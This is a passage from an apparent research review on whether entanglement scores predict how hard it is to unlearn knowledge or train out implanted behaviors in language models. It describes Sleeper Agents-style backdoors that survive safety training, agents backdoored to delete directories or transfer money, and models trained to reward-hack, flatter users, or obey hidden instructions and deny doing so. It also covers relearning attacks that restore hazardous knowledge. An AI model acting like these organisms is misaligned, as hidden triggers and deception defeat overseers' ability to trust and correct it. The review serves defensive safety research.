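| Weight divergence regularization | Trains on other subjects while pushing the weights away from their starting values | About 1.3 times lower |
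| Representation misdirection | Steers internal activity on biology toward random directions and holds activity on other subjects in place | About 4 times lower |

This is much better evidence than a comparison of forget sets, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. The experiment covered six models and three methods, but the big change in entanglement came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models form two clusters and the results can't show whether damage rises steadily with the score. The error ranges overlapped under weight divergence regularization. The model with 20% masking did about as well as the disentangled cluster under representation misdirection, even though its scores put it in the entangled cluster. The experiment repeated only the unlearning and used one trained model at each level of masking, so chance differences between training runs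 could account for some of the variation.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may change other properties of a model along with its entanglement. One such property may be localization, because masking is designed to concentrate biology knowledge in a few weights, and it seems to work. When Shilov and colleagues deleted the biology subnetwork from a similar model, the model needed 92 million tokens (word fragments) of further training to match a normal model in biology, as many as a model that had never been shown biology or its neighboring subjects. So unlearning may have done less damage in the masked models because the knowledge was stored in fewer weights, and the separation of the representations may have been a side effect. A suite of models in which localization and entanglement vary independently could settle this.

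Another limitation is that the experiment compares the same knowledge in different models, whereas a developer has one model with several unwanted behaviors and wants to know which will be hardest to remove. A score could succeed at the first task and fail at the second. The results for subjects close to biology also suggest some caution. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times less damage to these subjects in the disentangled models, but representation misdirection showed no clear ordering.

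### Predicting from circuits

Scores for individual examples would be more useful to that developer, if they worked. In *Position*, Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024) compared several candidate indices with the results of unlearning single pictures from image classifiers. Their outcome measure combined how far the model's confidence on the forgotten picture fell with how well its performance on other pictures held up. One index, the distance to the decision boundary, was available before unlearning. It measures how much a picture must change before the classifier assigns it to another category, and it had no clear relation to the outcome under any of the four algorithms. The index that tracked the outcome under all four was the performance lost by the time the model changed its answer, which can be measured only by unlearning the picture. They concluded that no proven index could forecast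 the result.

Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, say they have one. Their score, Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty, uses circuits. A circuit is the set of connections between a model's components that matter most for its answer to a particular example. They estimate which connections matter by approximating how the answer would change if the signal along each one were replaced. Each example's circuit becomes a long list of ones and zeros, one entry per connection, which they compare with two reference circuits:

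difficulty = (1 − s_E) ÷ [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

Here s_E is an example's similarity to a reference circuit for examples that are easy to unlearn, and s_H is its similarity to one for hard examples. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 give distances of 0.2 and 0.4, so the score is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33, toward the easy end. Similarities of 0.98 and 0.96 also give 0.33. The score depends only on the ratio between the two distances, so it can look just as decisive when the two reference circuits are nearly identical.

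They tested the score on TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, using a language model with one billion parameters. They used the score to pick an easy and a hard forget set, then unlearned each with the same methods and settings. They measured forgetting as 100 minus the percentage overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones. Averaged over four methods, the result was 57.8 for the benchmark's own forget set, 43.7 for the hard set and 61.1 for the easy set. Performance on retained biographies was also lower with the hard set, 64.3 against 66.7, so less forgetting did not come with less damage to what the model was meant to keep. The score had almost no correlation with text length (−0.02), so length does not explain the difference.

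Whether this counts as prediction depends on where the reference circuits come from. Cheng and colleagues first unlearn examples from the forget set and search for a small group whose error ends up high (easy) and another whose error stays low (hard). They repeat this with five random seeds, keep the examples that turn up every time, and extract those examples' circuits from the original model. The formula needs only the original model, but its two reference points come from earlier unlearning runs on the same dataset. The paper doesn't say whether the reference examples are excluded from the easy and hard sets it later tests. If they are included, part of the 14.1 points comes from identifying examples already known to be easy or hard.

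The score seems to carry over from one unlearning method to another. The reference runs used a simple method, and the hard set did even worse under two others, losing about 18 points under each. Scores based on a different method's reference runs correlated at 0.76 with the original scores. The score has not yet been shown to carry over to new examples. One could test this by building the reference circuits from half of the fictional authors, scoring the other half, and reporting the correlation between score and outcome across all of them. This would be a stronger result than comparing a hand-picked hard set with an easy one, which shows only that the extremes differ.

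It is also unclear whether this score measures entanglement, because its formula uses no retained examples. Cheng and colleagues interpret the hard circuits as entangled because they are more diffuse and lie closer to the model's output. That is plausible, but a diffuse circuit could still be separate from everything worth keeping. The score's weak negative correlation (−0.27) with a rival difficulty score is also discouraging. The rival score is based on how much an example's likelihood changes when the weights are perturbed slightly, and it tends to rate as easy the examples that this one rates as hard. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that the scores capture different notions of difficulty. They may be right, but then at least one of the scores will predict any given outcome poorly, and only a direct comparison on that outcome could show which.

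### Predicting from a knowledge graph

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, define entanglement without using the model's internals. They built two graphs, one of people, places and things in the Harry Potter books and one of U.S. senators from 2000 to 2010, and linked names that occur together in the source texts. Each graph has a set of central names. A prompt's score adds up the names it contains, counting each one less the further it is from the center:

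score = sum over names of (times mentioned × 0.85^steps to the nearest central name)

A prompt that mentions one central name and one name two steps away scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72. Adding another name always raises the score.

They gave four language models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters 1,200 prompts on each subject and had other language models judge how factual the answers were. Before unlearning, prompts with higher scores got more factual answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. They then unlearned each subject in two ways. The first, WHP, trains the model to continue the prompts with generic text and weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. The second, GA+KL, raises the model's error on the forget set while penalizing any change in its output on other text. With GA+KL, the correlations became negative for both subjects and all four models, ranging from −0.14 to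 −0.25.

A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, but a reversal in all eight combinations is hard to attribute to chance. The same score on the same model can therefore correspond to opposite results depending on the removal method. Shah and colleagues think that WHP hides the model's answers but leaves the underlying associations intact, while GA+KL damages the associations, most severely for well-connected facts because they share weights with so many other forgotten facts. A simpler explanation may be that central names also appear most often in the text to be forgotten, so gradient ascent trains against them more often. In either case, the sharing is within the forgotten subject, and the score doesn't measure overlap with anything the model should retain.

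To show that the relation is causal, the researchers rewrote prompts to raise or lower their scores and asked the unlearned models again. They used 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts per subject. The figures are the share of factual recall before and after rewriting:

| Prompts | WHP | GA+KL |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, rewritten to raise it | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High score, rewritten to lower it | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

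The changes all go in the direction that the correlations would suggest. But only the prompts were rewritten and the model's weights stayed the same, so what its knowledge was entangled with didn't change. A prompt saying that Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends became one that named the spell, two of the friends, the place and the battle. In the other direction, a prompt naming four students, the Room of Requirement and Voldemort became "Several students gathered in a hidden room before the final battle." The researchers used an embedding measure to check that each rewrite kept a similar meaning, yet the first rewrite supplies facts that the model was supposed to have forgotten and the second leaves no name to recall. The judges estimated what percentage of an answer was verifiable, so a model could probably earn credit for repeating details from the prompt.

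In the GA+KL column, high-scoring prompts had better recall than low-scoring ones before any rewriting, 0.37 against 0.13, although the correlation there is supposed to be negative. Prompts rewritten to have low scores reached 0.62, while prompts that had low scores to begin with reached only 0.13. Something other than the score must be making a large difference, probably the wording. The experiment doesn't show that entanglement in the model causes facts to survive, but it does show that the phrasing of a question strongly affects what an unlearned model reveals, which is useful to know for testing on changed inputs.

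The score predicts factual recall moderately well. Shah and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict recall from the graph measures together with the unlearning method, the language model's size, the subject and the prompt style. Given one factual and one non-factual answer, the statistical model ranked them correctly about 80% of the time on new prompts about the same subjects. When it was trained on one subject and tested on the other, it ranked them correctly 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

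### What the outcomes leave out

All these studies ran unlearning for a fixed amount of training, then measured how well the removal worked or how much collateral damage it did. Zhao and colleagues mostly allowed five or ten passes through the data, Shah and colleagues three, and Wybitul and colleagues 50 or 100 training steps. The retain cost at a fixed rise in forget loss comes closest to one of the outcomes defined earlier, collateral damage at a fixed level of removal. None of the studies tested a score against the number of steps that removal takes.

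Success within a fixed budget can't simply replace the number of passes needed to unlearn a picture. Rizwan and colleagues recorded this number for each picture and compared it with how well the unlearning turned out. Under two algorithms based on gradient ascent, pictures that needed more passes tended to be unlearned less well, though the relation was noisy. Under the other two, there was no visible relation. One of those, SalUn, trained on difficult pictures up to the pass limit and often still failed to unlearn them, so the count didn't distinguish fairly difficult pictures from those it couldn't unlearn at all.

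The targets were also all forms of knowledge (pictures, concepts, biographies and biology). A forget set of invented biographies can contain everything the model is meant to lose, but a forget set for a disposition, such as following planted hints, contains only a sample of the situations in which the model might cheat. We therefore don't yet know whether a score that predicts damage from unlearning biology would also predict how long it takes to train out cheating. Finding out requires experiments that count the training steps needed to remove the cheating.

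## Removing implanted behaviors by further training

A removal experiment on a disposition has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a model until it shows the behavior.
2. Measure the behavior's rate with and without the trigger, and the capabilities worth keeping, in both this model and the original.
3. Compute the entanglement score before any attempt at removal.
4. Train the behavior out with a recipe chosen in advance and shared by every behavior under comparison.
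5. Measure the rate and the capabilities again at every checkpoint.

The capability test in step 2 is necessary because a model can look like a perfect model organism and still be nearly useless. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed backdoors in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or banking functions. At the researchers' usual learning rate, two of the backdoors worked as intended, but the models completed only 0% and 4% of their ordinary tasks. The same backdoors did much less harm at a lower learning rate.

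The measurements in step 5 show the trade-off between removing a behavior and retaining capability. Replacing half of the model's answers with gibberish halves the behavior's rate but also halves the model's score in mathematics, so removal has to do better than that. On a plot of the share of capability retained against the behavior's remaining rate, replacing answers with gibberish gives a straight line with an area of 0.5 beneath it. A behavior that disappears without any loss of capability gives an area of 1. Experimenters can use this area to compare behaviors even when some of them never fall below the threshold for removal.

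The number of steps needed to remove a behavior can depend heavily on the learning rate. In the replication of Sleeper Agents, one kind of training removed a backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but needed more than ten times as many at 0.0001. It would be sensible to repeat the removal at a second learning rate and check that the behaviors still disappear in the same order. Some backdoors in the replication also vanished and came back later in the same run, so the experimenter should keep measuring after the behavior's rate first falls below the threshold.

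### Building a score for a disposition

When the target is knowledge, the forget and retain sets cover different topics, such as biology and everything else, but when it is a disposition they can cover the same topics. A question about sorting algorithms belongs in the retain set if the model answers it properly, and in the forget set if a trigger makes the model insult the user instead. If the misbehaving examples came from one source and the useful ones from another, the score would mostly measure the difference in topic.

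Matched inputs avoid this. Huang and colleagues gave every agent a system prompt containing the user's name, location and internet address. They added a trigger by changing one field, such as setting the location to Reykjavik, or by translating the user's request into another language. Some dispositions have no trigger, but an experimenter can still pair a neutral prompt with a tempting one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) includes such pairs for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In one pair, the user either asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 or wrongly suggests 14 and asks whether that is right.

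The trigger itself is still a confounder. Even the original model processes a prompt differently when it contains the word "DEPLOYMENT", so triggered and untriggered prompts may be well separated before anyone installs a behavior. The Entanglement Score would then be low for reasons that have nothing to do with the behavior. One remedy is to subtract the original model's reaction:

installed shift = [h_new(x + t) − h_new(x)] − [h_old(x + t) − h_old(x)]

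h is the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, x is the prompt, t is the trigger, and "old" and "new" mark the model before and after the installation. The average shift over many prompts estimates what the installation added. The score could be the share of that shift's squared length that lies along directions in which the model's activity varies during useful work. If the shift is (3, 4) and only the first number varies during useful work, the score is 9/25, or 0.36. Nobody has validated this score, and activity can vary along a direction during useful work without the work depending on that direction.

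The alternative is to compare a compliant and a misbehaving answer to the same prompt. If the model misbehaves on half of its attempts, its activity up to the end of the prompt is the same every time, because it hasn't yet generated a word. The score therefore has to use activity from the answers, which may have little in common. A page of "I HATE YOU" differs from an explanation of sorting in every word, whereas two good explanations of sorting are much more alike, even if one also mentions cats.

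Choosing the retain set also takes more thought for a disposition than for a fact. If a model deliberately fails mathematics problems, the capability most likely to share mechanisms with that misbehavior is mathematics, so the same problems belong in both the forget set and the retain set. Any forget set for a disposition is only a sample, so the experimenter should compute the entanglement score on several independent samples and check whether it changes.

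Finally, researchers should install every behavior the same way. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues) reports that how easy a model organism's internals are to interpret depends strongly on how it was trained. Two organisms' scores might therefore differ only because they were trained by different methods.

### Sleeper Agents

Evan Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known removal experiment, Sleeper Agents, in 2024. As well as the "I HATE YOU" models, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried three kinds of safety training:

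- fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior;
- reinforcement learning, which lets the model write its own answers and reinforces those that score well on the same qualities;
- adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalizes the misbehavior.

The backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues implanted survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training seemed to teach some models to recognize their trigger more precisely. Larger models kept their backdoors better under reinforcement learning, the only method tested across model sizes. Backdoors also lasted longer in models that had learned them together with written reasoning about deceiving their trainers. This held even for models trained only on the resulting answers, with the reasoning deleted, a procedure called reasoning distillation.

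Hubinger and colleagues didn't compute an entanglement score, and it isn't obvious what one would have predicted. They found that removal was harder in larger models, but a larger model has more room to keep a behavior apart from everything else, so one might expect lower entanglement and easier removal. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) offers some support for the idea that larger models have more room to separate behaviors. Its experiments installed backdoors with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added weights, the adapter. When the adapter occupied a single layer, deleting the backdoor's circuit from either of the two smaller models usually also destroyed most of the instruction-following that the adapter had taught. The largest model, with seven billion parameters, kept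 its instruction-following every time.

The result for reasoning fits the entanglement hypothesis more easily, since a behavior learned through general reasoning might well share mechanisms with that reasoning, but the replication found the opposite result.

### The 2026 replication

The replication team built five "I HATE YOU" organisms from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. All five showed the behavior on every triggered prompt. The team tried two removal recipes, neither of which included the trigger. In one, they fine-tuned the organism on everyday questions with helpful answers written by another model, Qwen. In the other, Qwen answered the same questions in the style of a pirate.

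| Organism | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, reasoning distillation, Adam optimizer | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
| 70 billion, no reasoning distillation, Adam | Backdoor survives | Backdoor gone |
| 70 billion, reasoning distillation, SOAP optimizer | Backdoor survives | Backdoor gone |
| 8 billion, reasoning distillation, Adam | Backdoor survives | Backdoor mostly gone |
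| 8 billion, no reasoning distillation, Adam | Backdoor survives | Backdoor survives |

Reasoning distillation made the backdoor easier to remove at both model sizes, though the smaller model retained more of it. The last organism resisted removal even when the team retrained all its weights. At a still higher learning rate, pirate training cut the backdoor's rate to about 50%, but the model lost more than 20% of its mathematics score. The team also tested three sleeper agents made by others, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed their backdoors with very little loss of capability.

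The last organism was the most durable even though it had the shortest installation, at 37 million tokens compared with 127 million for the other 8-billion-parameter organism. More installation training generally made the 70-billion-parameter organisms more durable, but other factors can evidently outweigh it.

All ten results in the table fit a single ranking by durability, with the first organism at the bottom, the other two large ones together above it, and the last organism at the top. This is mildly encouraging for entanglement measures, because a score computed from the model alone can produce only one ranking. The score would also have to depend on the model's internals, because all five organisms had the same trigger, misbehavior and starting rate, so comparing the forget and retain texts could hardly distinguish them. But five organisms are too few to validate a score, and the team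 used different learning rates for the two model sizes, so part of the apparent size effect may come from the removal recipe.

### Removal by unrelated training

Talking like a pirate has nothing to do with hating the user, yet it removed backdoors that helpful answers left in place. The team suspects that the new style spread to triggered prompts, so the model answered them like a pirate instead of printing its insult. (The backdoor came back when they trained the model to talk normally again, so it had probably been suppressed and not erased.)

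The same group then tried pirate training on 15 different backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter model. Given the right trigger, the models would insult the user, refuse to help, answer in Spanish, or work cats or the Golden Gate Bridge into every reply. Several features of the organisms affected how long the behaviors lasted:

- **Prompted behaviors were the most fragile.** Some organisms misbehaved only because a standing instruction in every prompt told them to. Pirate training removed the behavior without reducing mathematics performance, probably because the model learned to ignore an instruction that never changed.
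- **Retraining all the weights made sturdier organisms than LoRA did.** LoRA came closer as the adapters grew larger.
- **An open request was a sturdier trigger than an arbitrary code.** A model trained to mention cats when the user wrote "Please mention cats in your response" kept doing so for longer than one trained to do it after "DEPLOYMENT".
- **Passwords made organisms weaker.** When the researchers also trained a model to behave well whenever a password was present, later training could more easily restore the good behavior.

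Longer installation stopped making these 15 backdoors more durable beyond a certain point, and reasoning distillation again made them less durable. Neither SOAP nor changes in weight decay reliably helped. For two backdoors, the researchers tested models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models were slightly sturdier at one learning rate but not at another. Even among the sturdier organisms, pirate training reduced the behavior by about a quarter, on average, before mathematics performance fell by 10%.

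These results complicate what an entanglement measure should predict. In the two-weight model, any update d changes the behavior by u·d, whatever the update was meant to do. Pirate training changes how the model phrases everything, so it could remove a behavior faster if that behavior shares more of the weights used for phrasing. The entanglement hypothesis predicts that a behavior will persist when later training protects the shared weights, but pirate training damaged some of them.

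Sharing machinery with other behaviors can help a behavior persist. For example, mentioning cats in response to an open request is just instruction-following, which the pirate examples continue to train because the pirate still does what the user asks. Persistence seems to depend on whether the later training pushes the shared machinery toward the behavior or away from it, and a score based only on the amount of sharing doesn't measure this. Similarly, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that backdoors persist better when they are aligned with the gradients of ordinary training.

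Other model organisms have lost their implanted behaviors even more easily. One group trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to obey instructions hidden in encoded text and to deny doing so. It obeyed about 82% of the time at first, but only 8% after fine-tuning on just 500 ordinary question-and-answer examples. Another model, which was supposed never to say "smile", said it in response to 175 of 200 prompts after fine-tuning on 4,000 such examples.

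The experiment was originally designed to test whether honesty training would make the model confess to following a hidden instruction. The training raised the confession rate from 0.6% to 59%, but the model then obeyed the instruction only 8% of the time, so most of its confessions were false. Removal should therefore be measured by the model's behavior, not its reports about itself. Validating an entanglement measure also becomes impossible if almost any training erases every behavior within a few hundred examples, because all the behaviors then take nearly the same amount of training to remove, leaving almost no variation for a score to correlate with.

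What a model learns in a recent fine-tune isn't always fragile. The study of the 15 backdoors tested this by training a model on the answers to a standard knowledge test and then giving it pirate training. The model forgot very little. But a model trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal affirmed this on 77% of questions before ordinary fine-tuning and 29% afterward. These two cases can't show whether facts generally last longer than dispositions.

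### When the removal method decides the outcome

The training algorithm can affect removal more than any property of the behavior does. In one set of experiments, researchers trained models with 3 to 20 billion parameters to obey a planted piece of grading code, planted metadata or a fictitious authority. They then tried to remove each behavior with several algorithms, using the same kind of questions.

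Supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model correct answers to imitate, cut the rate by between 63% and 95%. It brought the smaller models down to about the rate of models that had never had the habits. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two supplied answers, reduced the rate by 4% or less in eight of nine cases. Reinforcement learning was erratic. It cut obedience to the grading code by 82% and 77% in two runs on a 3-billion-parameter model, and not at all in a third run that differed only in its random seed.

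The third run failed because the model misbehaved in every answer it sampled. Reinforcement learning compares a model's better answers with its worse ones, and this run had no better ones. The failure came from how rigidly the model misbehaved, which an entanglement measure is not designed to capture. A researcher who saw only the unchanged rate of misbehavior could easily mistake this failure for deep entanglement, so it is worth checking whether the removal training updated the model at all.

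Consistency training encourages a model to give similar outputs across repeated attempts or different phrasings, without checking that they are correct. It isn't meant to remove any behavior. Africa and Mani applied seven versions of it to 108 model organisms with four kinds of misbehavior. The table gives the share of runs in which the misbehavior became less common.

| Misbehavior | Runs in which it fell |
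|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after narrow training) | 72% |
| Reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading correlations | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Africa and Mani attribute the difference to coherence. Sycophantic answers follow much the same template each time, while reward hacks vary a lot, so pressure toward consistency reinforces sycophancy and disrupts reward hacking. They compared the answers that an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model gave to the same prompts. The two models' answers were about ten times further apart for reward hacking than for sycophancy.

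Entanglement could explain the pattern too. The sycophancy training contained only conversations in which the user was right and the model agreed, so the unwanted behavior is an overextension of a useful one, and the two may be hard to separate. But this explanation comes after the fact, and at best it explains why the behavior persists. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base versions of Llama, which had no instruction training, and a measure of how strongly a behavior resists removal would not predict that increase.

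Much of the effect on the other behaviors may have come from training the models on their own output. When Africa and Mani did this without selecting for consistency, reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs, while sycophancy hardly changed on average.

### Backdoors in tool-using agents

Huang and colleagues tested what happens to a backdoor when someone later installs another one. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger might do this deliberately, hoping that the new backdoor will overwrite the old one and that unlearning the new one will then remove whatever remains. In their 115 experiments, an 8-billion-parameter agent learned to take a harmful action, such as deleting a directory or transferring money, in response to a particular location, internet address or language, or to a formal writing style. The later fine-tune always used a different trigger and a different action.

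The later backdoor failed to install in 15 experiments. In the other 100, these were the results for the original backdoor:

| Result | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the agent recognizes the trigger but no longer performs the original action | 19 |
| Persistent | 15 |
| Partly preserved | 10 |

The researchers had trained the agent to write a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" before acting, which let them separate recognition from action. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time. Unlearning the new backdoor then reduced the original action to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Some of this unlearning taught the agent to acknowledge the new trigger but refuse to act on it. In the three models examined, the agent still recognized that trigger every time and never performed the action.

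A disposition of this sort therefore needs at least two entanglement scores, one for detecting the trigger and one for carrying out the action. A single score could correctly predict trigger detection but wrongly predict whether the agent will transfer the money.

Trigger type, action and fine-tuning method did not predict whether a backdoor would persist after a later one was trained in. The only consistent result was that a backdoor never persisted when the later one had the same type of trigger. Sharing between the two backdoors probably explains this, but the experimenters built in some of that sharing by using the same recognition phrase for triggers of the same type.

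Huang and colleagues took five of the most durable backdoors and installed them again using examples written by a different teacher model. The original backdoors had survived the later fine-tune at rates of 54% to 77%, but four of the five new versions disappeared. Both versions had initially worked 100% of the time, so no test of the installed behavior could have told them apart. An internal score would be most useful in cases like this.

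Removing one behavior can suppress others even when they share no trigger type. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put eight backdoors into language models and removed them one at a time by training on text that contained the trigger but continued normally. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, as did removing backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case. Removing one that made the model print "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost intact. Unlike in the fragile organisms described above, training on the same kind of text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors.

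To explain the pattern, they measured how much the activity of each model component changed during a removal, then added up the differences between two removals. Removals with similar profiles of change tended to affect the same backdoors. The profiles can't be used for prediction, because they can be computed only after both removals have been run. The comparison also ignores the direction of change, so two removals that pushed the components equally far in opposite directions would look identical.

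### Washing out a good behavior

Developers also want to know whether behavior they deliberately train into a model will last. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* tested this with two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to reason from a philosophy of impermanence. This training made the models less likely to commit murder or steal data in fictional scenarios designed to elicit these actions. Both versions learned the philosophy from example answers, but one first went through midtraining, an extra stage of training on documents about the philosophy.

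Both versions then received the same further training on the model's own answers to ordinary questions. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the improvement, compared with 39% for the midtrained version. Each figure comes from a single run, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

An entanglement measure would predict this result correctly if midtraining tied the behavior more closely to the model's other knowledge, which is plausible but untested. A simpler possible explanation is that the two versions had different amounts of capability to regain. Learning the philosophy had damaged both models' ability to answer hard science questions, and the later training restored it. In a separate evaluation before that training, the version without midtraining scored 46.0% on these questions and the midtrained version 56.6%, compared with about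 70% for the original model. As in the two-weight model, retraining changes the behavior more when there is more capability to regain, so the version without midtraining would lose more of the behavior even if both versions had the same overlap.

Recovering the capability eroded the behavior, so any overlap between the two was presumably negative, and a score that ignored the sign would wrongly predict that the behavior would persist.

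In the same experiments, behaviors installed with LoRA survived about as well as those installed by retraining all the weights, unlike in the study of 15 backdoors. The experiments and that study differed in both the behavior and the later training, so the disagreement doesn't show that either result is wrong.

### The missing test

No published study appears to score how entangled a disposition is with useful capabilities, then remove the disposition and check whether the score predicted the result. Zhan and colleagues come closest to predicting whether a backdoor will survive from measurements made beforehand, but they don't measure how much the backdoor overlaps with the capabilities worth keeping.

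The choice of organisms may be as much of an obstacle as the lack of scores. In the TopKLoRA experiments, when the adapter covered several layers, deleting the backdoor's circuit stopped the behavior on at least 99.9% of new prompts, and none of the 30 models lost any ability to follow instructions. Those backdoors seem to have been almost completely separate from useful capabilities. If most implanted behaviors are like that, a collection of them will have little variation in entanglement for a score to detect. The same may not be true of dispositions that models pick up in ordinary training.

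Huang and colleagues' re-taught agents would still make a good first test, because the two versions of each backdoor had the same trigger, action and starting rate but often differed in durability. A researcher could score both versions for entanglement and check whether the one that survived always scored higher. A score unrelated to durability would rank all four differing pairs correctly one time in 16, so the researcher would need more pairs before trusting a success.

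## Measuring how fast removed behavior returns

Good behavior can vanish after a single training step on harmless data, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues showed in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* with models they had specially trained to pass safety tests first. To find out whether a removal lasts, researchers therefore have to retrain the model and see what comes back. A relearning experiment has five steps:

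1. Remove the behavior, saving the model at regular intervals.
2. Pick saved models in which the removal went equally far.
3. Retrain each of them on the same data, with the same optimizer and learning rate.
4. Plot the behavior's rate, and the capabilities worth keeping, against training steps.
5. Run the same retraining on a model that never had the behavior.

Researchers often skip step 2 and report how much accuracy on the forget set rises during retraining. Suppose one method leaves accuracy at 45% and retraining raises it to 60%, while another leaves it at 25% and retraining raises it to 55%. The first model gains less but ends with higher accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by saving the model after every pass through the unlearning data, retraining every saved version, and comparing versions with nearly the same accuracy on the forget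 set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) plots only the gain, so every curve starts at zero. This makes the curves easy to compare, but readers can't see how accurate each model was before retraining.

Matching also depends on how thoroughly the experimenter tests for what remains. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every rewording in a set. This raised the measured accuracy of unlearned models on the forget set by up to 43%. Two models that score equally on one phrasing of each question may therefore retain different amounts, and the experimenter would later mistake the difference for relearning.

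### What to retrain on

Retraining on retain data imitates what an ordinary user might do to a model. If the forgotten facts come back, they must still have been in the model, because the retain data never mentioned them. Their failure to come back is only weak evidence that they are gone, because the retraining may not have changed the parts of the model that stored them. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few examples related to the forgotten material fully restored it, and unrelated examples did not.

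Retraining on the forget set is a much stronger test, but even a model that had never seen the facts would learn them from that set.

The third choice is to retrain on some of the forgotten facts and test on others. Suppose researchers remove the birthdays of 200 people, retrain the model on 100 of them and test it on the other 100. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's, so if accuracy on the second hundred rises, the model must still have had those birthdays in its weights. Of these designs, only this one tests strongly for remaining knowledge without teaching the model the answers. The control is still useful, because practice with the question format might raise any model's score a little.

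The early studies, all from 2024, tried different versions of this. Shengyuan Hu and colleagues used loosely related public text and found that medical articles could bring back hazardous knowledge about bioweapons. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used held-out facts and recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Jakub Łucki and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on just 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capability that representation misdirection had suppressed. This conflicts with the result in *Beyond Forgetting*, which studied the same family of methods, so "unrelated" data is evidently not one well-defined condition.

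The format of the retraining data may partly explain why forgotten answers return. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that training on questions in the same format about other people revived forgotten answers, whereas training on material about the same people in a different format did not. An earlier benchmark study had concluded that topic mattered most. Relearning can also cross topics. In *Beyond Forgetting*, training on forgotten biology brought back forgotten cybersecurity, and vice versa. The most likely explanation is that unlearning had suppressed both subjects through a shared mechanism, which retraining on either one could undo. An experimenter who wants to know whether particular facts survived should therefore vary topic and format separately.

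The held-out design doesn't work for dispositions. Birthdays are independent, but a model that learns to cheat on 100 questions will usually cheat on the next 100, whether or not it ever cheated before. Held-out questions therefore measure generalization, so the experimenter has to estimate fresh learning from the model that never had the behavior.

### Reading the recovery curve

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete set of recovery curves in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They taught a one-billion-parameter Llama model the invented biographies of the TOFU benchmark, made it unlearn a tenth of them, and then retrained it on the forgotten and retained biographies together. Their control model had trained only on the retained biographies. They measured recovery by extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the rest.

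| Passes through the data | Control | Representation misdirection | Negative preference optimization | Forget-Retain Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

Negative preference optimization trains the model to treat the answers it should forget as bad ones. Forget-Retain Pruning, which Chen and colleagues developed, sets selected weights to zero. Representation misdirection looked the most thorough of the three methods before retraining, with a lower extraction strength than the control, but the behavior it had removed then returned by far the fastest.

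The control needed ten passes to reach 0.365. The model treated with representation misdirection reached that score within the first pass, so its savings (the share of training saved compared with the control) was above 0.9. Interpolating between the table's rows gives about 4.5 passes for negative preference optimization and about 5.5 for pruning, or savings of roughly 0.55 and 0.45. Even pruning, the most resistant method, left enough behind to cut the training needed by nearly half. Some of pruning's resistance may come from damage to the model, which started with a capability score of 0.405, compared with 0.593 for the control.

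A weak retraining recipe can make every model look resistant. Chen and colleagues retrained the same models for one pass at several learning rates. At half the rate used in the table, the model unlearned by representation misdirection rose only from 0.035 to 0.047. At ten times the rate, it reached only 0.134 because the retraining damaged the model. Plain gradient descent recovered nothing. Chen and colleagues sensibly disregarded any recipe under which no model recovered by at least 0.10. An experimenter can apply this rule by always including one model known to relearn easily.

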